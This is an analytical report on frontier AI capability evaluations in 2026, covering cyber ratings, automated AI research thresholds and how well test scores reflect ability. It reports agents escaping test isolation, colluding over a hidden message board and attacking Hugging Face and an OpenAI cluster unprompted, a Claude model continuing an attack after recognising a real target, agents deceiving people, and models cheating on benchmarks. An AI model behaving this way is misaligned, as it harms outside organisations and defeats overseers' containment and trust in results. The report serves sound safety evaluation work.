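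Peter Haigh of the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

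Haigh's view seems right. The lack of defenders in the tests leaves a serious gap in the evidence about well-protected organisations, but it matters much less for organisations that have nobody watching their networks.

### How OpenAI rated Astra

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex with that rating as a precaution. It also rated the later GPT-5.6 Sol High. On 7 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was Critical.

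To be Critical, a model must either find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal.

OpenAI published three main pieces of evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

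The unreported flaws are the strongest evidence, because a model cannot have memorised something nobody had published. But they may not meet the threshold as written. The examples cover two browser targets and one operating system, while the framework requires "many" systems. OpenAI also described Astra as working "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker claim than working without human intervention. The announcement gave no example of a complete attack on a hardened network. AISI's results on Zero Energy are better evidence of that capability, but they came three months later.

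An outside test gave a mixed picture. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the company compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on its FrontierCyber challenges:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra was clearly better, but it failed most of the hard challenges and all of the elite ones. The difficulty labels may be a poor guide to how hard the challenges are for models, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

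It is therefore hard to say which finding would have kept Astra below Critical. Astra failed Irregular's elite challenges and is still rated Critical, so failing them was evidently not enough. The most natural rule would have kept Astra at High if it produced no new working exploit when experts tested it for a fixed time on a fixed list of hardened systems. OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe such a rule, and says only that the investigation as a whole led to the conclusion.

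The vague threshold probably did little harm here, because OpenAI chose the stricter rating, which delayed its own product. But OpenAI could have used the same evidence to defend a High rating by arguing that a few systems are not "many". It could prevent such arguments by publishing the list of systems, the time allowed and the number of successes needed to reach the threshold before it tests the next model.

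OpenAI decided its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, but it limited what most users could do. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. More defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for prohibited cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky and added monitors that could stop the model if it seemed to be doing something unauthorised.

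Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these safeguards could mistakenly interrupt ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity. The safeguards may also protect the public only for a while. Haigh expects models with openly published weights to have similar abilities during 2027.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. It had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests, to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI intended each agent, a copy of a model working on its own task, to be isolated from the others and the internet.

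The agents shared one service, which supplied them with software. Some used it to leave messages for one another, then exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

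Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and no person had told them to carry out either intrusion.

The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that appeared impossible, and most had already found the right answers by cheating. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how agents obtained their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

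OpenAI had several opportunities to prevent the attack:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert traced it to an ExploitGym test, but advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of the shared service. They repaired it, and OpenAI resumed cyber tests two days later.

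OpenAI did not notice the later activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance. It also says that the company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This claim is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the monitoring may work less well on a different kind of attack.

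The outside investigation supports the main account but has limits. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied mostly the week of the attack. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they say such agents are often unreliable. They did not check OpenAI's own report.

The incident is also evidence about capability. OpenAI says Astra was the first model it rated Critical, so it had not given the research model that rating. Yet agents running the research model had found and exploited unknown flaws in real companies' systems without human direction. That sounds close to OpenAI's definition of Critical, though the systems may not have been hardened or critical enough to count. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone, so a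 test designed around agents working alone could miss what a large group can do.

### Other breaches during tests

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations in six of these runs. The earliest cases were from April. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

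Anthropic's instructions stated that these models had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environment. The models could therefore reach real systems without breaking out, and they mostly treated the ones they came across as part of the exercise. In one case, harmful code that Claude Mythos 5 had put online ran on 15 real computers.

Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That fairly describes how the incidents began but fits less well with what happened later, because Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack even after recognising that the target was real.

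Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Developers run so many tests that a failure this rare will still happen from time to time, and one failure can affect people who have never heard of the test.

Meta also reported an incident in early August, according to Infosecurity Magazine (Maundrill, 2026). RANE (2026) reports that during a cyber test by AISI, a government body, agents running Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out unauthorised activity and tried to deceive real people.

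### Why a thorough test is dangerous

A developer has to turn off a model's refusals to find out the most it can do. A refusal shows that the safeguard worked on that occasion, but not what would happen if someone got around it. The developer also wants realistic conditions, because real attackers have the internet, good tools and plenty of time. These choices make the test more informative, but they also make an accident more likely. In OpenAI's tests, for example, agents that used more reasoning were more likely to join the unauthorised message board.

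Realistic tests can also lead a model to mistake a real company for part of the exercise, because test networks often contain convincing company names and documents.

Developers can avoid some of this danger without learning less from their tests. They can monitor the model and tell it clearly which systems it may attack, neither of which makes it less capable. Anthropic thinks such an instruction would probably have kept Claude off the internet. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for its public products could reduce attempts to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off and still obtained a striking result.

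But testing a model without internet access still provides little evidence about attacks that depend on it. Developers also have to build the barriers around a model before they know how good it is at breaking them. The most capable models are therefore the most important to test and the hardest to contain. By September, AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

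### What developers changed

OpenAI paused some training after the attack and rebuilt much of its test environment. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, high-risk code written by models must now run in isolated virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network controls. These tests have no direct or indirect access to the live internet, though some can use stored copies of web pages. The aim is for a model that breaks through one barrier to still face another.

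OpenAI also monitors the reasoning and actions of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in every test that uses tools. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the test if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour would have been short enough to interrupt even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy, which took more than five hours, but it might be too long for hundreds of agents working together or for a model that needs only one more step.

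Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found signs of the breaches. It then planned to monitor test transcripts continuously and check its contractors' environments more carefully. A developer's own precautions are little help if a contractor leaves a test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI has promised to recommend security controls to its outside testers. AISI published an update on 1 October about changes to its own test environment and the work still to do.

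The new controls have not ended the problem. On 20 September, a month after OpenAI announced its stricter rules, one of its research models gained limited internet access during training.

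## Tests for automated AI research

A model that can do AI research is dangerous mainly because it could speed up AI development. If models do much of the work of building their successors, each generation could arrive sooner and do more of the work on the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Models' abilities in biology and cyberattacks would then improve faster too, and developers would have less time to test each model before using it to build another.

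Companies also use these models internally before releasing them. The models behind Anthropic's recent gains finished training between July and October 2026 and are unreleased, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A test run just before public release would come too late to catch risks from internal use.

Developers have an advantage in testing for this capability because they can look at their own progress. With biological weapons, an attacker might work harder than the testers to get a model's best performance. Google doesn't expect any other group to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it may count the acceleration of its own research as evidence.

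### Anthropic's two-part test

A model meets Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if it could plausibly double the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic does not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is close to replacing its researchers, according to Zinner. The acceleration test matters more for now, because a model could meet it by helping researchers a great deal, even if it couldn't replace any of them.

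The doubling must hold against both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. A single jump caused by a larger computing budget would not count.

### Why doubled productivity is not doubled progress

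In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each grow threefold in an ordinary year, which multiplies to ninefold growth. Doubling the pace means two years' progress in one, or 81-fold growth, since the second year's gain multiplies the first. Growth of 18-fold, twice the usual ninefold, would be only about 1.3 years' worth of progress.

Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress, because productivity is only an input to research. By Anthropic's figures, if AI doubled the pace at which algorithms improve, efficiency would grow ninefold in a year while compute still tripled. Effective scale would then grow 27-fold, which is one and a half years' progress at the usual rate. To reach 81-fold, or two years' progress, with compute still tripling, efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, three times its usual pace.

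Making researchers faster may not even double the pace of algorithmic improvement, because they still have to wait for experiments to run. Suppose a ten-week project consists of four weeks of writing code and studying results and six weeks of waiting for experiments. If the researchers work twice as fast, the project takes eight weeks and goes 1.25 times as fast. If they work twelve times as fast, it still takes more than six weeks and goes about 1.6 times as fast.

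OpenAI's High level, which compares a model to an engineer assisting every researcher, concerns productivity, so a company could reach it well before its pace of progress doubled. The leading indicator for the Critical level is a superhuman research agent, and the lagging indicator is a fivefold speed-up in progress sustained for several months. Three months at that speed would bring fifteen months of progress at the earlier pace, so a company that waited for the lagging indicator would act very late.

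OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, has a section on tests for the High level of self-improvement but none on tests for the Critical level. It has sections on Critical tests for both biology and cyberattack.

### Engineering tasks and time horizons

The simplest tests give a model a well-specified piece of research engineering, such as making a program run faster, and score the result automatically. Models have become good at these tasks, so testers also check how long a task a model can complete.

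METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of this, resembles the one AISI uses for cyber tasks. METR fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to the time each task would take a skilled person. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR mostly uses software tasks because they have clear success criteria and agents can check their own work, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

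A model's time horizon depends on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 percent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. A researcher who wanted the work done properly four times out of five could therefore hand over only much shorter tasks than the 50 percent figure suggests.

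The test suite also has few hard tasks. Even after METR expanded it in January 2026, only 31 of its tasks would take a person eight hours or more. When a model succeeds at most of these, few failures remain to show the task length at which its success rate falls to half, so the estimate depends on extending the curve beyond the data. METR therefore considers values above 16 hours unreliable on this suite (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That spring, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Cheating by models also distorts the estimates.

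Even a longer horizon would be little evidence of how well agents do open-ended research, which requires deciding what is worth trying and whether the answer is convincing. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on this kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

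Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge someone else's attempt at their own question strictly. The result is still decent evidence that these models could not have replaced a research team. It is much weaker evidence that they could not speed up research, because an agent that does all the engineering could save a lot of time for a researcher who chooses the questions and checks the answers.

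### Measuring the pace of progress

A capability index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. If the number used to rise by ten points a year and now rises by twenty, progress on those benchmarks is twice as fast. Anthropic uses its own version of an index by Epoch AI.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR would not have been surprised if the true rate had been 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

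The estimate depends heavily on which models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR got a higher figure by adding newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that nothing had changed apart from one jump with Mythos. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the choice of benchmarks also matters.

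| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | At least 1.5 times | Mowshowitz |
| Anthropic, with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times | Infobae |
| METR, on Anthropic's index, with unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The Indian Express |
| METR, with other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Lorica |
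| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times | Lorica |

These estimates make some acceleration likely, but they don't establish a doubling. The uncertainty is larger than it looks, because in the ninefold example a speed-up of 1.5 would mean 27-fold growth in a year and a speed-up of 2.8 would mean about 470-fold.

METR says the index might mislead in either direction. Its tasks are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement on messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. On the other hand, METR found signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the index had sometimes understated growth in models' real-world impact.

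### Is AI the cause?

A doubling counts towards Anthropic's threshold only if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it is very uncertain about this and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

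If that guess is right, automation would easily count as a substantial cause, but the doubling would be harder to establish. Suppose the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI is responsible for 80 percent of the rise. Without AI, the pace would now be 1.2. Anthropic's test requires double the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. Progress is twice as fast as before, but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, so the threshold has not quite been met.

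Ajeya Cotra of METR reads the evidence differently. Mowshowitz quotes her as writing that, based on METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold seems to have been crossed already. Her view is reasonable, because METR's range for the speed-up is wide. If AI accounts for the same share of the speed-up, a pace of about 2.7 would be double the rate without AI, and METR would not have been surprised by a pace of 3.

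Outsiders can do little to settle the question. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and might help other companies to go faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason is a plausible safety argument, since the danger is that AI progress will accelerate. But it would apply to almost any good evidence about this threshold, so the public would always have to take someone's word for whether the threshold had been crossed.

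### Asking the staff

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The average estimate had been roughly half that a few months earlier, when staff were using Claude Mythos 5.

METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because an individual's speed-up can differ from the company's. In the ten-week project example, a twelvefold speed-up for individuals made the project only about 1.6 times as fast.

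Anthropic had relied on a survey before, in its February Risk Report. METR (2026) reviewed it in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR's complaints about the survey included its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's earlier research had found that people are bad at answering such questions accurately. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

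Polls may still be useful for spotting changes. If the same people answer the same question every month, their errors may stay fairly constant, so a sudden rise in their answers would be a reason to look at better data.

### Recording who does the work

Anthropic proposed a more systematic record in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. One measure is the share of AI research and development that AI performs. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work as of August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the result could be too high if Claude tends to overrate its own contribution.

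In the same month, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress. The two findings are consistent, because the index measures a share of the work and the threshold concerns speed. If people do as much work as before and everything that Claude leads is extra, people's work is 74 percent of the total, so the total is about 1.35 times what it was. Claude would have to lead half the work before the total doubled, and progress might take even longer to double, for the reasons already given.

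This calculation leaves out Claude's help with the other 74 percent, which could contribute more than the work Claude leads. In a passage of METR's report quoted by Mowshowitz, interviewees said that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that models' fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. A company could therefore reach the doubling while its automation index was still low. It could also have a high index without any doubling, if models took over routine tasks that had not been slowing the research.

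The index is best used as an early warning. A rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months means the way Anthropic does research has changed quickly, even if a yearly trend in benchmark scores does not show the effect yet.

### Can a company recognise the doubling in time?

Suppose a company's pace of progress doubles on 1 January, and it finishes a model every three months. The model it finishes at the end of March scores unusually well, but one good score could be a fluke. By the end of September the company has three such models and can be fairly confident of the trend, but it has already made eighteen months of progress in nine months, using models it had not yet treated as dangerous in this way.

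In the first version of its filing to investors, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later it added that it had failed to do so in the past, according to Zinner. METR thought that Anthropic's August report, taken as a whole, understated the acceleration under way at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

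Anthropic avoided this delay in its determination of 10 November by relying on expected progress. In that version of the filing, it also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. A few days earlier, Anthropic had kept METR from describing some evidence, including forecasts of how future models would perform.

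Forecasts of this kind can easily be wrong. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research usually brings diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. If well-informed people underestimated the speed-up, a company that waited until it was confident in its forecast could still act too late.

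A company can therefore recognise a doubling in advance only if it is willing to act on weak evidence. Anthropic was right to do so, because its plan for this threshold is largely security research, better records and more thorough assessments of its models, which would be useful even if the acceleration never came. A false alarm would do the company much less harm than a missed doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports treating the threshold as an early warning. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

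The case for acting early would be weaker if the threshold required a halt, as OpenAI's Critical level does. A company would then have a strong reason to dispute every uncertain estimate, and much of the evidence in this section is open to dispute.

A waiting period would not depend on measuring the acceleration. Anthropic already keeps new frontier models out of most research on their successors for 14 days. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The longer period seems more realistic if outsiders are to learn much about a model before it helps build the next one. METR needed 11 weeks (77 days) to reach its tentative estimate, with extensive help from Anthropic's staff.

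## Whether test scores show what a model can do

A model can fail a test of something it is able to do. This matters because developers often argue that a model is below a threshold because it did badly on their tests. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of questions. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. In a test of translation, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator, but it could not include a French–English dictionary, because the dictionary would supply the capability. A model may therefore possess a capability even if nobody has found a prompt that elicits it.

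To infer from a failed test that a model lacks a capability, a developer has to assume that:

- the testers got the model's best performance
- they gave it enough attempts
- the test resembled what an attacker would do
- the model was trying to succeed

### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. Testers can improve the prompt, add tools such as a web browser, give the model more time or train it further. They can also change the scaffold, the software around the model that determines when it plans, uses tools and checks its work.

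The choice of scaffold alone can change a score a great deal. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for a general assistant, such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst. For GPT-5.5, the gap was 6 points. Opus also gained more from the structured scaffolds on these questions than two smaller Claude models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold.

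The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so the tools may explain part of the 28-point difference. This makes the result less useful for comparing scaffolds, but it is still as useful for judging danger, because an attacker could change both the scaffold and the tools.

Starace also cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues that ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. The model solved 33 percent of the problems with little elicitation and 62.2 percent with more. A developer with a warning level of 50 percent would have reached opposite conclusions from the two results. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about a test configuration unless it describes the elicitation.

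### Computing budgets

Models can also do better when testers let them work for longer. Testers usually set the limit in tokens, which cover the text a model reads as well as its reasoning and answers. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI larger token budgets than testers normally allow. They also let the models submit many answers to each question and counted the best one.

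| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain from larger budget | Average gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
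| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The two kinds of gain overlap because models used some of the larger budget to submit more answers. The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain, since the test had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

Answering repeatedly raised scores on every benchmark, but the size of the gain could depend on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when it was not. Such feedback is more realistic for some threats than others. A hacker often finds out at once whether an attack has worked, whereas someone trying to make a biological weapon may not find out for weeks.

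McFadyen and colleagues also examined ten models' results on AISI's cyber puzzles. All ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so even this budget was too small to measure their full ability. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, partly because they could solve harder tasks. A developer that keeps the budget small to compare model generations fairly may therefore underestimate its newest model the most.

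A larger token budget doesn't always help, though. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), models achieved nearly all their successes on one set of hacking tasks with fewer than 2.5 million tokens, and doubling that budget would have added almost nothing. One model often ran out of tokens on the tasks it failed, but it may have been using them unproductively. By contrast, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that four agent systems kept improving between 100,000 and 100 million tokens, with smaller gains as the budget grew.

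Testers therefore have to keep raising the budget until the score stops improving. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the score at each budget instead of a single number. This would let readers see whether the score was still rising when the test ended. However, a score can also level off because the model had poor tools or too little time.

### Removing refusals and training for the task

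A model may refuse a task it can do, so testers use helpful-only models, which do not refuse. They can also train a model on the dangerous task itself, as an attacker who had the model's weights could.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b further before releasing its weights. The company first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. It then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles.

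The released model scored zero on questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. After biology training, it did better than the human experts. Its gains in biology came partly from ending refusals and partly from greater ability. The trained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, although OpenAI had trained it specifically for this.

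The hacking training achieved much less. The model's score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, possibly by chance, and none of the other methods OpenAI tried added more than four points. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either area even after this training. This result is much better evidence than a low score from the released model, because an attacker would have to do better than OpenAI's own training methods. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this is possible, since they used simple scaffolds and fairly small training datasets.

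### Allowing for later improvements

People may find better ways to use a model after the developer has tested it. METR (2024) therefore suggested a safety margin to allow for improvements by the developer before the next tests, or by malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if someone steals the weights. If a score of 60 percent would be dangerous, and the developer expects better scaffolds to add 15 points before the next tests, it should act at 45 percent.

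Anthropic described such a margin in its policy of May 2025, which it has since replaced. Under that policy, the company would test models without their safety training and consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts that a realistic attacker could use. It would leave headroom in case someone stole or modified a model in the months after testing. It would repeat the full set of tests when effective compute had grown fourfold, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Staff would also forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next full tests.

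It is hard to know how large to make the margin. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, by Eli and Joel, discusses a measure called the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would produce the same improvement. If a new tool helps a model as much as tripling its training compute would, the gain is 3. Under Anthropic's old rule, a model could have almost four times the effective compute of the last fully tested model, plus nearly six months of better tools. If those tools had a gain of 3, the margin would have to cover almost twelvefold growth.

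Anthropic wrote that such effects were very difficult to estimate. The 29-point difference in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores suggests that a margin of a few points could easily be too small.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* proposes that developers forecast improvements in elicitation methods and keep testing models as those methods advance. This works best for a model that the developer hosts itself, because the developer can add safeguards if the results become worrying. It can't do that once the weights are public, and Redwood doubts that any test could reproduce everything the machine learning research community might do with them. Open models therefore need a larger safety margin.

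### What repeated failure shows

A model that rarely succeeds can still be dangerous to someone who is able to try many times. If it solves a task in 5 percent of independent attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in *n* attempts is:

1 − 0.95^*n*

If a model has a 5 percent chance of succeeding on each independent attempt at a task, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 40 percent in 10 attempts and 92 percent in 50. A tester who gave the model 10 attempts, as AISI usually does on its cyber ranges, would see only failures about 60 percent of the time, while an attacker who made 50 attempts would probably succeed.

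Repeated failure only sets an upper limit on a model's true success rate, as with the thirty failures in the example of Karnofsky's 10 percent threshold. At 95 percent confidence, the limit after *n* failures and no successes is about 3 divided by *n*. The true rate could therefore still be as high as about 5 percent after sixty failures, and ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 failures.

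Whether such low rates matter depends on how easily an attacker can try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75 percent of them. They thought this many attempts might be practical for a well-resourced attacker searching for flaws in a private copy of a program, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

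An average score can hide how much more attempts would help. A model that averages 5 percent on 100 tasks might have a one-in-twenty chance of solving each task on any attempt, or it might always solve five tasks and never solve the rest. With fifty attempts at each task, the first model would solve about 92 tasks at least once, while the second would still solve only five. Developers could remove this ambiguity by publishing the success rate for each task.

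### Choosing which attacker to imitate

Testers must also decide whose abilities and resources the test should represent. Someone using a public chatbot can change the prompt but not the model's weights, whereas a thief with the weights can train the model further. McFadyen and colleagues point out that testing with a large budget shows more about what well-resourced attackers could do, while testing with a small one shows more about what people with few resources could do.

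In testing gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing and knew how to train models, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Some of their training data took more expertise to assemble than a novice would probably have. The results are therefore a reasonable upper estimate of what a novice could get from the model, but a less cautious estimate for a state with its own specialists.

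A test can closely resemble an attack and still give little warning before a model becomes able to carry one out. In OpenAI's simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. This was good evidence that the models could not yet carry out such attacks alone, but it didn't show whether any of them was close. Easier tasks or partial credit can show this, which is one reason to keep the simpler tests.

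### Scores that are too high

Test scores can also overstate what a model can do. One common cause is contamination, which means that the model saw the questions or answers during training. For example, Starace used GAIA questions whose answers are public and did not carry out a planned check on questions whose answers are secret. Contamination probably matters less for the comparison of scaffolds, since each model had the same training whichever scaffold it used.

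Testers can reduce contamination by writing new questions. For gpt-oss, OpenAI asked biologists with doctorates to write questions about laboratory protocols that they had used and that were not available online. During testing, it also blocked the model from websites containing solutions to the hacking puzzles.

Faulty tests can raise or lower scores. A scoring program that accepts incomplete work gives too high a score, and one that rejects correct solutions to 20 of 100 tasks gives even a perfect model only 80 percent. In Starace's experiment, a software fault stopped many of Opus's runs with the better scaffolds. When Starace counted those runs as failures, the gap between scaffolds was 14 points instead of 28.

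Cheating is a growing problem. METR (2026) defines it as improving a test result by exploiting bugs in the environment or using methods that the task forbids. In June 2026, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR calculated the model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, in three ways:

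| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

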